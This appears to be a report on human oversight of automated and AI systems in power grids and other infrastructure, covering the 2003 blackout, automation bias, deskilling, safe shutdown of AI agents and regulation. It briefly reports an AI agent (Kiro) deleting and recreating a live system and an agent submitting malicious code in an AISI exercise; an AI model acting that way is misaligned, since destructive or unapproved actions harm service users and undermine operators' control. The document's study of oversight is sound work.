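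A person is a safeguard only if they have correct information, enough time, the skill to judge the situation, a working means to intervene and permission to use it. The gas controller in the Merrimack Valley saw the pressure rise but had no valve to close. If each condition held on 90 per cent of occasions, independently of the others, all five would hold on only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Each would have to hold on about 98 per cent of occasions for all five to hold on 90 per cent, the rate HSE assumes for an operator responding to an alarm.

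### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, ran its grid with a computer system that raised an alarm when a line disconnected or a measurement left its permitted range. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how the company lost those alarms. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data accumulated unprocessed. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring grid operators.

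At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. The stalled program moved automatically to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The company's IT staff received a page for each failure, restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

Meanwhile, lines began to touch trees that had grown too tall. The table lists the main losses on the 345 kV network:

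| Time | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | First line hits a tree, at 44% of its rated load | |
| 15:32:03 | Second line hits a tree, at 88% | 26 minutes |
| 15:41:35 | Third line hits a tree and stays out, at 93% of its emergency rating | 10 minutes |
| 16:05:57 | A relay disconnects the overloaded Sammis-Star line | 24 minutes |
| 16:08:59 | Another line into northern Ohio disconnects | 3 minutes |
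| 16:09:06 | Another line disconnects | 7 seconds |
| 16:10:36 | Lines start to disconnect across Michigan | 90 seconds |
| 16:10:45 | The north-east separates from the rest of the eastern grid | 9 seconds |

By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. The blackout affected 61,800 MW of demand, and some places in the United States had no power for four days.

The operators had received many clues by telephone. A neighbouring company called at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's staff had no alarm for it and saw no problem. At about 15:35 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes and said, "I know something ain't right." The control-room staff rarely told one another about such calls. At 15:42 one of them told the IT staff that the computers did not seem to be updating, about 88 minutes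 after the last valid alarm.

The operators had taken the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy, and FirstEnergy's system had no way to warn them that the alarms had failed. Engineers can prevent this mistake with a heartbeat, a test signal that the alarm program sends at regular intervals to a separate device. If the device had expected a signal every minute and sounded after three missing ones, the operators would have known about the failure by about 14:18.

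Better information might not have been enough to prevent the blackout. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57, about a fortieth of the demand eventually affected, would have averted the wider blackout. It had been less confident in *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of its interim report, where it estimated that operators would have needed to cut 1,500 to 2,500 MW at about 15:46, and that it might already have been too late.

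FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely and would have had to send staff to disconnect others. Its operators had never trained for emergencies on a simulator. They had permission to cut customers off, but the task force thought operators might hesitate for fear of lawsuits or retaliation. The task force recommended that legislators protect operators who follow approved guidelines.

### Response times and the speed of a cascade

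A person can stop a failure only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time available

Records of real emergencies suggest that a response can take from several minutes to an hour. In the Merrimack Valley, 26 minutes passed between the first high-pressure alarm and a technician isolating the regulators. PJM needed up to nine minutes to restore the balance after its largest data-centre disconnection. In 2003, cutting scheduled power transfers, the usual way to relieve an overloaded line, took 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect. These times cover whole responses by organisations under pressure, so they are weak evidence of how fast one operator can react. But even the shortest is many times longer than the half-minute in which the Iberian grid collapsed.

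NERC's rules in 2003 gave operators 30 minutes after a failure to return the grid to a state in which it could survive the next one. The deadline after the loss of the first line was 15:35:41. The second line disconnected at 15:32:03, about three and a half minutes earlier, so an operator could have met the deadline but acted only after the second line was lost.

At 15:35 a neighbouring company requested 350 MW of relief for the third line. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so operators checked why this one was so large. The check was sensible, but they were still working on it when the line disconnected six and a half minutes after the request. The task force later found that the relief would have had little effect anyway.

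These times suggest which kind of oversight is possible for each type of decision on a power grid:

| Decision | Time available | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a faulty line | Less than 0.1 seconds | Set limits in advance |
| Correct the frequency | Seconds | Set limits in advance and watch the results |
| Dispatch generators | About 5 minutes | Supervise, and approve unusual schedules |
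| Relieve a forecast overload | Tens of minutes to a day | Approve each action |
| Change relay settings or control software | Usually days or longer | Approve each change |

Dispatch is the difficult case for human approval. If a program sends setpoints to 200 generators every five minutes, an operator approving them individually would have 1.5 seconds for each. Approving the whole schedule at once leaves more time but makes a single bad setpoint easy to miss. It is more practical for software to accept schedules within agreed limits and refer the rest to a person.

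Limits set in advance also affect how much time operators have to act. Between 16:05:57 and 16:10:38.6 on the day of the blackout, relays meant to provide backup against distant short circuits disconnected 14 important lines. An overloaded line at low voltage can produce the same readings as a distant short circuit, and the relays acted according to their settings, which engineers had chosen with short circuits in mind, not operators' response time. The task force thought that without those disconnections the lines might have carried the overload for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into an object below. Operators might then have had time to recognise the problem and cut demand.

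### Following bad advice

Correct information and enough time do not help if an operator accepts whatever the computer recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can lead people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. FirstEnergy's operators overlooked problems in this way when they trusted the absence of alarms over telephone calls reporting trouble.

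Measurements of the effect vary widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI's recommendation was wrong on an easy case, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but the two groups presumably differed in other ways too.

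*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment in which an automated aid recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right. Participants followed 75.3 per cent of its correct recommendations and 56.6 per cent of its wrong ones. Making the aid more transparent did not significantly change how often they followed its wrong recommendations.

If an aid made 1,000 recommendations and ten were wrong, human approval at the rates in the experiment would block about four of the wrong ones and about 245 of the right ones. This is only an illustration, because people would probably trust such an accurate aid more. They would then reject fewer right recommendations, but might also let more wrong ones through.

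Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

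*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found a much smaller effect. Automation bias occurred in about 7 per cent of cases, and overall performance was better with AI. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The number of cases was small, so the study may have missed an effect on frequency.

Some of the variation comes from who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all used experts on realistic tasks, while many of the other nine paid online workers who had little reason to check the advice. Control-room operators are experts with a stake in the result, which suggests the lower estimates fit them better, but the radiologists were experts too. None of these experiments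 tested grid operators, so a utility cannot use them to determine its own error rate.

Warning people that an AI can make mistakes only weakly protects them from following its wrong advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells. On images for which the simulated AI's advice was wrong, the error rate was 4 per cent for unassisted people, 35 per cent for people with AI assistance, and 32 per cent for people who had both assistance and a warning. The warning helped more in a second phase, which tested whether people had adopted the AI's mistake. The error rates in that phase were 6 per cent for the unassisted group, 24 per cent for the assisted group, and 15 per cent for the group that was also warned.

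The design of the screen may affect whether operators correct an automated system's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when correction took extra effort. A control-room program that lets operators accept a plan with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it would give them a similar incentive to leave errors uncorrected.

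### Loss of manual skill

People also lose skills they no longer use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes AI for air traffic control that can predict aircraft paths and conflicts, so controllers need not work out the paths in their heads. Such a program can also create a new conflict while solving another. Controllers would need a mental picture of the paths to notice the new conflict, and they may not have one if they have relied on the program.

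IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, expects this kind of deskilling when tools take over managing conflicts. It wants controllers to stay active in the main control loops, with automation making recommendations. The federation has an interest in preserving controllers' work, but research on pilots gives its concern some support.

In 2014 Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues published a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. If grid operators are similar, they will forget how to choose a setpoint sooner than how to enter one.

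Gradual loss of skill is hard to measure in the laboratory. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* used an air traffic simulation with 204 undergraduates, half with each degree of automation. Students can lose track of the traffic during a session, but they don't have the professional skills whose decline would need to be measured. A study comparing experienced controllers before and after years of automation would be more informative, but much slower and harder to control.

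Emergencies are too rare to give operators enough practice. If a control system fails once in 11 years, which is HSE's best case, and five teams share the control room shifts, each team will face a failure about once in 55 years. Most operators would retire without seeing one, so they can learn to handle it only in drills.

### Switching off an automatic system

Switching off a controller is itself a control action, because the equipment keeps running. Depending on the design, a valve the controller was moving stays where it is, opens or closes. Someone then has to take over the controller's work.

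Even switching back on needs care. The gas controller in the first section adds a correction for the sum of past errors. Suppose an operator holds the pressure by hand at 3.8 bar for ten minutes while the program's target is still 4.0. If the program keeps adding up the error of 0.2 bar every second, the sum grows by 120. With Ki at 0.1, that adds 12 percentage points to the valve opening as soon as the operator returns to automatic control. Engineers avoid the jump by resetting the sum at the moment of transfer:

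sum of past errors = (present correction − Kp × error) ÷ Ki

The formula then gives the correction that the operator was already applying, and the valve does not move.

People can also forget to switch a system back on. On the day of the 2003 blackout, an analyst at MISO, the organisation coordinating the grid in much of the Midwest, was fixing a program that estimates the state of the network. *How and Why the Blackout Began* reports that he turned off the trigger that ran it every five minutes, corrected the fault, forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40. By then a line outage missing from the program's data was preventing it from reaching a solution, and full automatic operation did not resume until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began. A trigger that turned itself back on after half an hour, unless the analyst extended the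 pause, would have prevented the first of these problems.

After 15:42, FirstEnergy's staff discussed restarting the whole control system. This would probably have brought back the alarms, as a restart did early the next morning. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left them with even fewer functions for an unknown time. Their reasoning was understandable, but they could have made a better decision if they had known from a drill that a restart took, say, eight minutes.

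Some functions can stop for a while without harm. On the afternoon of the blackout, FirstEnergy lost automatic generation control twice, for about 14 and 13 minutes, with no apparent effect on the blackout. Other functions need far more staff to run by hand than a company has on duty. When British flight-plan processing failed in 2023, staff working by hand managed roughly 8 per cent of the usual workload at busy times. A manual mode is therefore adequate only for a limited amount of work and a limited time, and the company has to measure both limits.

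AI agents are harder to stop safely because they work in steps. If an agent is moving a district from one power line to another and loses its access after opening the first breaker but before closing the second, the district is left without electricity. The stop command should let the agent finish or reverse the transfer, or give an operator a list of what it has done and what remains. If the agent is doing something dangerous, the operator also needs a way to cut off its access immediately and restore the supply by hand.

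Arrangements for human approval, override and shutdown are easier to keep than to rebuild. Pendleton and colleagues urge companies and governments to add safeguards now, before AI becomes so embedded in infrastructure that removing it is prohibitively expensive. Staff costs are one reason removal might become so expensive. If a company dismisses the people who could run a process by hand, switching off the AI also stops the service.

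### Whether approval should be mandatory

Two of the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 support requiring a person to approve an AI system's actions. In AISI's exercise, a human maintainer refused an agent's malicious code, and Amazon introduced peer review after the Kiro incident. A person may also notice a danger that an interlock's designers did not foresee, and investigators can question a named approver.

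Human approval can become a formality. An operator who receives 400 requests in a 12-hour shift has an average of 1.8 minutes for each, even with no other duties. If nearly all the requests are sound, the operator sees little benefit from checking carefully. The operator may also see only the data the AI used, and so have no independent grounds for refusing. The company can then say that a human made the decision, and the operator takes the blame for a recommendation nobody could have assessed properly. Waiting for approval can also cause problems, as Waymo found when its cars waited for confirmation at junctions where the traffic lights were out.

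The objection is strongest where requests are frequent or urgent. In those cases, a law on human oversight would achieve more if it required people to approve the AI's limits, test them and review exceptions. Mandatory approval makes more sense for infrequent actions that are hard to reverse and leave time for a check, such as changing relay settings or opening a major line. The approver should have a separate source of information and be able to refuse without proving the AI wrong.

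A company can test whether operators check recommendations before approving them by having a supervisor insert wrong ones during simulator sessions and measuring the share that operators catch. A record of 2,000 approvals and no refusals is not enough, because it could mean that every recommendation was good or that nobody was reading them. The test has to be fairly large, since an operator who catches 20 out of 20 errors could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be missing up to 14 per cent. It takes 59 catches without a miss to bring that limit below 5 per cent. Operators may be more alert in a simulator than on an ordinary night shift, so a company could also plant errors during real work, provided that an interlock prevents the planted commands from reaching the equipment.

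## Laws, standards and incident investigation

Binding rules require some of the safeguards in the earlier sections and leave others to the owner. For example, the grid code specifies how a utility's generators must respond to a brief voltage dip, but the utility can choose whether to test its operators with planted errors. Sectors also differ in who approves an automatic system and in what happens when somebody changes its software.

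### Who authorises an automatic system

Aviation regulators must issue a type certificate for a design before it carries passengers. The certificate covers the flight-control software as well as the wings and engines. Engineers rank each function by the worst effect its failure could have, and the ranking determines how much analysis the software needs. A wrong ranking weakens every later check, as it did for MCAS on the 737 MAX. Software changes that could affect safety need fresh approval.

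Railway authorities approve new signalling and trains on the basis of a safety case, a documented argument that the equipment is safe. An independent assessor usually checks this argument. An assessor looking for danger has little reason to object to software that keeps a train stationary. The permanent lock-out on the Siemens trains, for example, made the railway less reliable, although it made each train safer.

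European countries approve each type of car before it goes on sale, and manufacturers must check whether a software update affects that approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the federal road safety regulator can demand a recall after they go on sale. Some states also require permits for driverless cars, and California's regulators withdrew Cruise's permits.

Owners of power stations and batteries use tests and computer models to show the grid company that their plant meets the grid code, and they must report changes to its technical capabilities. In the United States, Congress made NERC's standards enforceable through the Energy Policy Act of 2005 (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). Auditors check compliance mostly after a plant is running, so a wrong relay setting can go unnoticed for years.

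A telephone company's licence covers running a network and does not list the routers or scripts the company may use. Since 2022, British law has required operators to reduce the risk of anything that compromises a network's availability, but it lets them choose most of the methods. Cloud companies generally need no licence, although telephone companies, banks and utilities may depend on them.

### When the software changes or learns

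An approval applies to a particular version of a program. With conventional software, engineers can compare two versions line by line and retest the parts that differ. Retraining a learned model may change millions of numbers without altering the code, and nobody can tell from the numbers which behaviour has changed.

The simplest approach is to stop a system's learning before it enters service. Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States have concentrated on these frozen models, which they can test as a fixed product. IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, advises against using AI to correct faults in safety functions at SIL 2 and above. But a frozen model can lose accuracy as conditions change, so its owner eventually has to choose between keeping an outdated model and seeking approval for an updated one.

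Regulators can instead approve a range of changes in advance. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the supplier described in the original assessment. Suppose a supplier documents that it will retrain a model for detecting burst water pipes every month, and will install the new version only if it finds at least 95 per cent of the bursts in a fixed test set. A version that finds 96 per cent needs no new assessment, but one that also closes valves does, because the supplier never described that function. This approach relies heavily on the test set, which has to contain the kinds of burst that matter.

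### The guidance of December 2025

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies set out four principles for AI in operational technology: owners should understand AI and its risks, consider whether a particular use makes sense, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe practices. In its summary, the US National Security Agency tells owners to adopt AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

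The agencies illustrate the second principle with an invented company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets targets in advance, including 25 per cent less downtime, and requires that false alarms be rare. The main danger in the example is replacing a part too early. Predicting failures is a sensible first project, but the example offers little help to an owner who wants a model to control equipment directly, such as by moving a valve.

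The agencies hold that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They want staff to put an AI's recommendations through the same change process as recommendations from people. They urge caution with AI that influences control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where an AI updates control logic, they suggest safety thresholds that trigger human intervention, which helps only if the process leaves operators time to respond.

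The failsafe advice is more concrete. Owners should decide in advance the level of AI performance below which the process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and should document how to bypass the AI. A water company might switch from a learned pumping schedule to a fixed one whenever the forecast has been more than 10 per cent wrong for an hour. Someone must then keep the fixed schedule up to date, which is easy to neglect when it hasn't been needed for two years.

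The agencies warn against using language models in safety decisions because such a model can invent a plausible but false reading or explanation. Their document describes all actions taken under it as voluntary and does not forbid the practice. The agencies also acknowledge that existing international technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. An owner who wants to follow the advice strictly may therefore find no suitable certificate to ask a supplier for.

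### Advice on AI agents

Six agencies, including CISA, from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published advice on agents on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is stricter than the December document. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. A utility that followed it would not let an agent open breakers. But the agencies wrote mainly for office computing, and they refer readers to the December document for operational technology.

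Several recommendations correspond to failures described in earlier sections. The agencies want software to check an agent's permission at every action instead of once at the start, because a permission can go out of date while the agent works. AWS's slow Enactor relied on a similarly outdated check. The agencies also say agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the advice that a person should approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. According to the press account of the Kiro incident, the agent decided to delete and recreate a live system, which would have needed such approval.

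A single rule for all agents is crude, since summarising alarms and switching lines carry very different risks. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four modes of oversight and assigns them to infrastructure sectors according to task complexity, risk level and the severity of consequences. This scheme would permit more automation where mistakes would do little harm. It would also require each task to be classified correctly, and Boeing's ranking of MCAS shows how serious the consequences of a wrong classification can be.

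Voluntary advice can acquire some legal force, because after an accident a court or an insurer may ask why a company ignored its own government's recommendations. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) tells clients to prepare for rising compliance expectations and to keep records of how they reduced the risks. The reasoning is plausible, although law firms profit from compliance work.

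### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

It is unclear whether this category includes models that run infrastructure directly. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describe safety components as parts that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitoring. On a literal reading, a model that warns of dangerous pressure is high-risk, but one that runs the pumps might not be, because the network needs it to function. The definition in the articles is broader and would probably include the pump controller whenever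 its failure could hurt someone. An ordinary demand forecast probably falls outside the category.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, document the design and ensure that the system logs its operation. The system must tolerate faults, and a person must be able to understand its limits and stop it. The Act names automation bias as a risk the overseer should be aware of. In most infrastructure cases, suppliers assess their own compliance. Companies that use the systems must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

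Aircraft, trains and road vehicles remain mainly under their own approval laws. Under the Act, European lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they next revise the detailed rules for those sectors.

None of the infrastructure duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that suppliers needed were late, and an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027. Systems in use before that date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that plans to install a high-risk system in early 2028 therefore has a reason to install it before the deadline instead.

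### North America

Grid regulators in North America do not appear to have issued a binding standard for AI that controls the grid. NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association has summarised. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, is voluntary and applies to every industry. In August 2026 the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI (2026), announced a shared method for judging whether an AI system is ready for use at a utility. It will include levels of autonomy, known types of failure and a free assessment tool. More than 25 organisations are contributing, including utilities, technology companies and regulators, and many of them want to use or sell the systems that the method will assess.

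Existing rules apply to AI even where there is no AI standard. A grid operator has to keep frequency within limits whether a person, a formula or a neural network chooses the setpoints. NERC's cyber-security standards require companies to authorise changes to important control computers, whoever wrote the software. These rules do not go out of date when the technology changes. They are weaker when the danger comes from how the system reached its decision, since a learned controller can meet every limit for a year and then break one the first time conditions are unusual.

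The regulation of data centres as electricity consumers shows how much advice regulators may give before they make a rule. After the Virginia disconnection of July 2024, NERC published guidance and then, in September 2025, an alert. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC found the industry's procedures still insufficient and issued its highest-level alert in May 2026. Of the 33,282 MW of data-centre load that NERC evaluated, grid models could not predict how 25,504 MW would behave in a disturbance. NERC can require the companies it regulates to respond to an alert, but it cannot penalise them for ignoring the recommendations.

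On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year, together with criteria for registering the data centres themselves. The record disconnection of 3,800 MW came six days later. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards passed NERC's final ballot in October and would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. The proposals came 28 months after the first large disconnection and cannot bind a data centre until FERC approves them.

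### Would the rules have required the missing safeguard?

AI did not cause any of the physical failures in this report, so neither the AI Act nor the agencies' advice would have applied to them. The comparison is still useful if we imagine a learned system in the same position. The Merrimack Valley pressure regulators needed a pressure reading from the pipe they were feeding, the Iberian plants needed correct relay settings, and Facebook needed a limit on how much of its network one command could disconnect.

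| Instrument | Independent measurement | Correct relay setting | Limit on a network change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector rules at the time | No | In part | No |
| EU AI Act, for a high-risk system | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| December 2025 guidance | Advised | Not specifically | Testing advised |
| May 2026 agent guidance | No | No | Advised |

The station in the Merrimack Valley complied with the federal rule on backup devices. In 2020 Congress told the pipeline regulator to write a rule against overpressure from a common-mode failure, and the regulator proposed one in 2023. The AI Act would require a gas controller based on machine learning to be as resilient as possible to faults, and lists redundancy as one way to achieve this. A supplier could argue that two sensing lines provided redundancy, though both ran to the same abandoned main. The December guidance recommends alternative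 sensors, which are closer to what the station lacked, but companies may disregard the guidance.

Precise rules have been most effective for relay settings. After the 2003 blackout, NERC wrote a standard that generally requires transmission relays to be set so that they do not trip at or below 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal rating, even when voltage has fallen to 85 per cent of normal. A line rated at 1,000 amperes must therefore be able to carry 1,500 without its relay disconnecting it. An auditor can check this from a settings file. FERC approved the standard in 2010, nearly seven years after the blackout. Spain already had numerical limits in 2025, but some plants broke them, and others complied with limits that left almost no margin. Numerical limits are effective only if they are well chosen and somebody inspects the settings.

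For network changes, the law mostly requires results or good management. European rules now oblige cloud and telephone companies to manage the risk of disruption, but they do not limit a program to disconnecting one site at a time. Of the instruments in the table, the agent guidance comes closest to such a limit, because it recommends isolating agents and restricting how much a failure can affect. It would apply to an AI agent that sent Facebook's command, but not to an engineer or an ordinary script that did so.

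### How failures are investigated

In aviation and rail, most countries have independent accident boards that can demand records, examine wreckage and interview staff. They investigate to prevent future accidents, not to assign legal blame, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. In the United States the NTSB also investigates pipelines, so the public knows about the e-mails and staffing changes behind the Merrimack Valley explosions. The NTSB still relies on manufacturers for expertise, and neither it nor its European counterparts can force a regulator to adopt a recommendation.

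Grid operators and regulators usually investigate large blackouts together. The panel on the Iberian blackout had the necessary expertise, but many of its members worked for grid operators, whose decisions were part of what it was investigating. The panel also needed recordings that some plant owners had never made. Registering data centres with NERC would help future American investigators, because NERC can require registered companies to supply data.

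The main public source on a cloud failure is usually the company's own report, which can be quick and technically frank. Facebook published its explanation the day after its outage, while the NTSB took about a year to report on the Merrimack Valley and the Iberian panel took nearly eleven months. But the company decides what to leave out. Facebook never explained the bug in its audit tool, and the public cannot settle the argument over Kiro because the evidence comes from Amazon and unnamed employees.

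Regulators receive more information about incidents than the public does. US telephone companies must report large outages to the communications regulator, which normally keeps the reports confidential. European law requires cloud companies and utilities to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, and a final report about a month after notifying them of it. From December 2027, suppliers of high-risk AI will have to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. The word "irreversible" may exclude many disruptions, such as the Iberian blackout, which operators reversed within 16 hours. Deaths or serious damage would have to be reported in any case.

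These arrangements distort the evidence in two ways. Accident boards investigate crashes and explosions thoroughly, but a failure that only stops a service may get no independent investigation. The FAA ground stop of November 2026 held up thousands of flights without an accident, and three weeks later the parties were still arguing over who had the logs. Company reports also concentrate on the mechanism of a fault. AWS described its race condition in detail but said much less about why nobody had found it earlier. The NTSB, by contrast, traced the gas explosions to engineering management. Network failures may therefore look more like pure software faults than they are.

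These records also can't be used to count failures involving AI. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes limited knowledge of where infrastructure companies use AI, and no widely used way to monitor its effect on resilience. RAND Europe is developing indicators with AISI, using detailed evidence from the energy and water sectors.

### The Carnegie study and the case against more regulation

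Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments, companies and other organisations immediately start applying established methods for managing new technology to reduce the risks of AI in infrastructure. Their case rests largely on timing. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats since they began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s, and Pendleton and colleagues see AI repeating the pattern with higher stakes. They also think current investment in AI is large enough to pay for added safeguards.

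Infrastructure and AI depend on each other, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. If a utility relied on a cloud model to restore power, and the model's data centre relied on that utility for electricity, a long blackout could disable the model while the utility still needed it. Backup generators would keep the data centre running for the first hours or days. A utility can remove the problem by keeping a restoration procedure that needs no outside computer, and a regulator could reasonably require such a procedure without knowing anything about the model.

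Opponents of further regulation argue that written requirements age too quickly. The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* warns against using that status as a "regulatory hammer" that slows adoption, and recommends flexible targets and fast recovery over checklists. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group quoted by SAN, objects to rules that single out one industry and wants NERC to respect the technical limits of data center equipment. Europe's delay supports part of this argument, since lawmakers set a deadline before the standards existed. The Merrimack Valley case does too, since a company could comply with the rule and still lack the safeguard.

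The history of the data-centre rules weakens the argument for relying on advice alone. Two years of guidance and alerts did not produce adequate procedures, probably because the owner who disconnects benefits while the harm falls on the grid. Binding rules make most sense when the harm falls on others. A company whose own turbine would break has a stronger reason to follow voluntary advice, though that reason did not prevent the accident at Sayano-Shushenskaya.

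At this stage, the case for rules about information is stronger than the case for detailed rules about design. A duty to report failures, log the commands of AI systems and list the systems that can change equipment would cost less than a new certification scheme and would not become obsolete with the next model. It would also supply the figures that both sides lack. Opponents could fairly reply that reports take staff time and that a central list of vulnerable systems would attract intruders, so the authorities would have to protect it.

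The next rules may follow a failure that had nothing to do with AI. At a December 2026 panel on AI-driven cyberattacks, Moira Bergin, a Democratic staff director on the House Homeland Security Committee, named the ground stop as one of the outages that had pressured members of Congress to act, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. A law limited to AI would not have required anyone to check the configuration of the network equipment involved.
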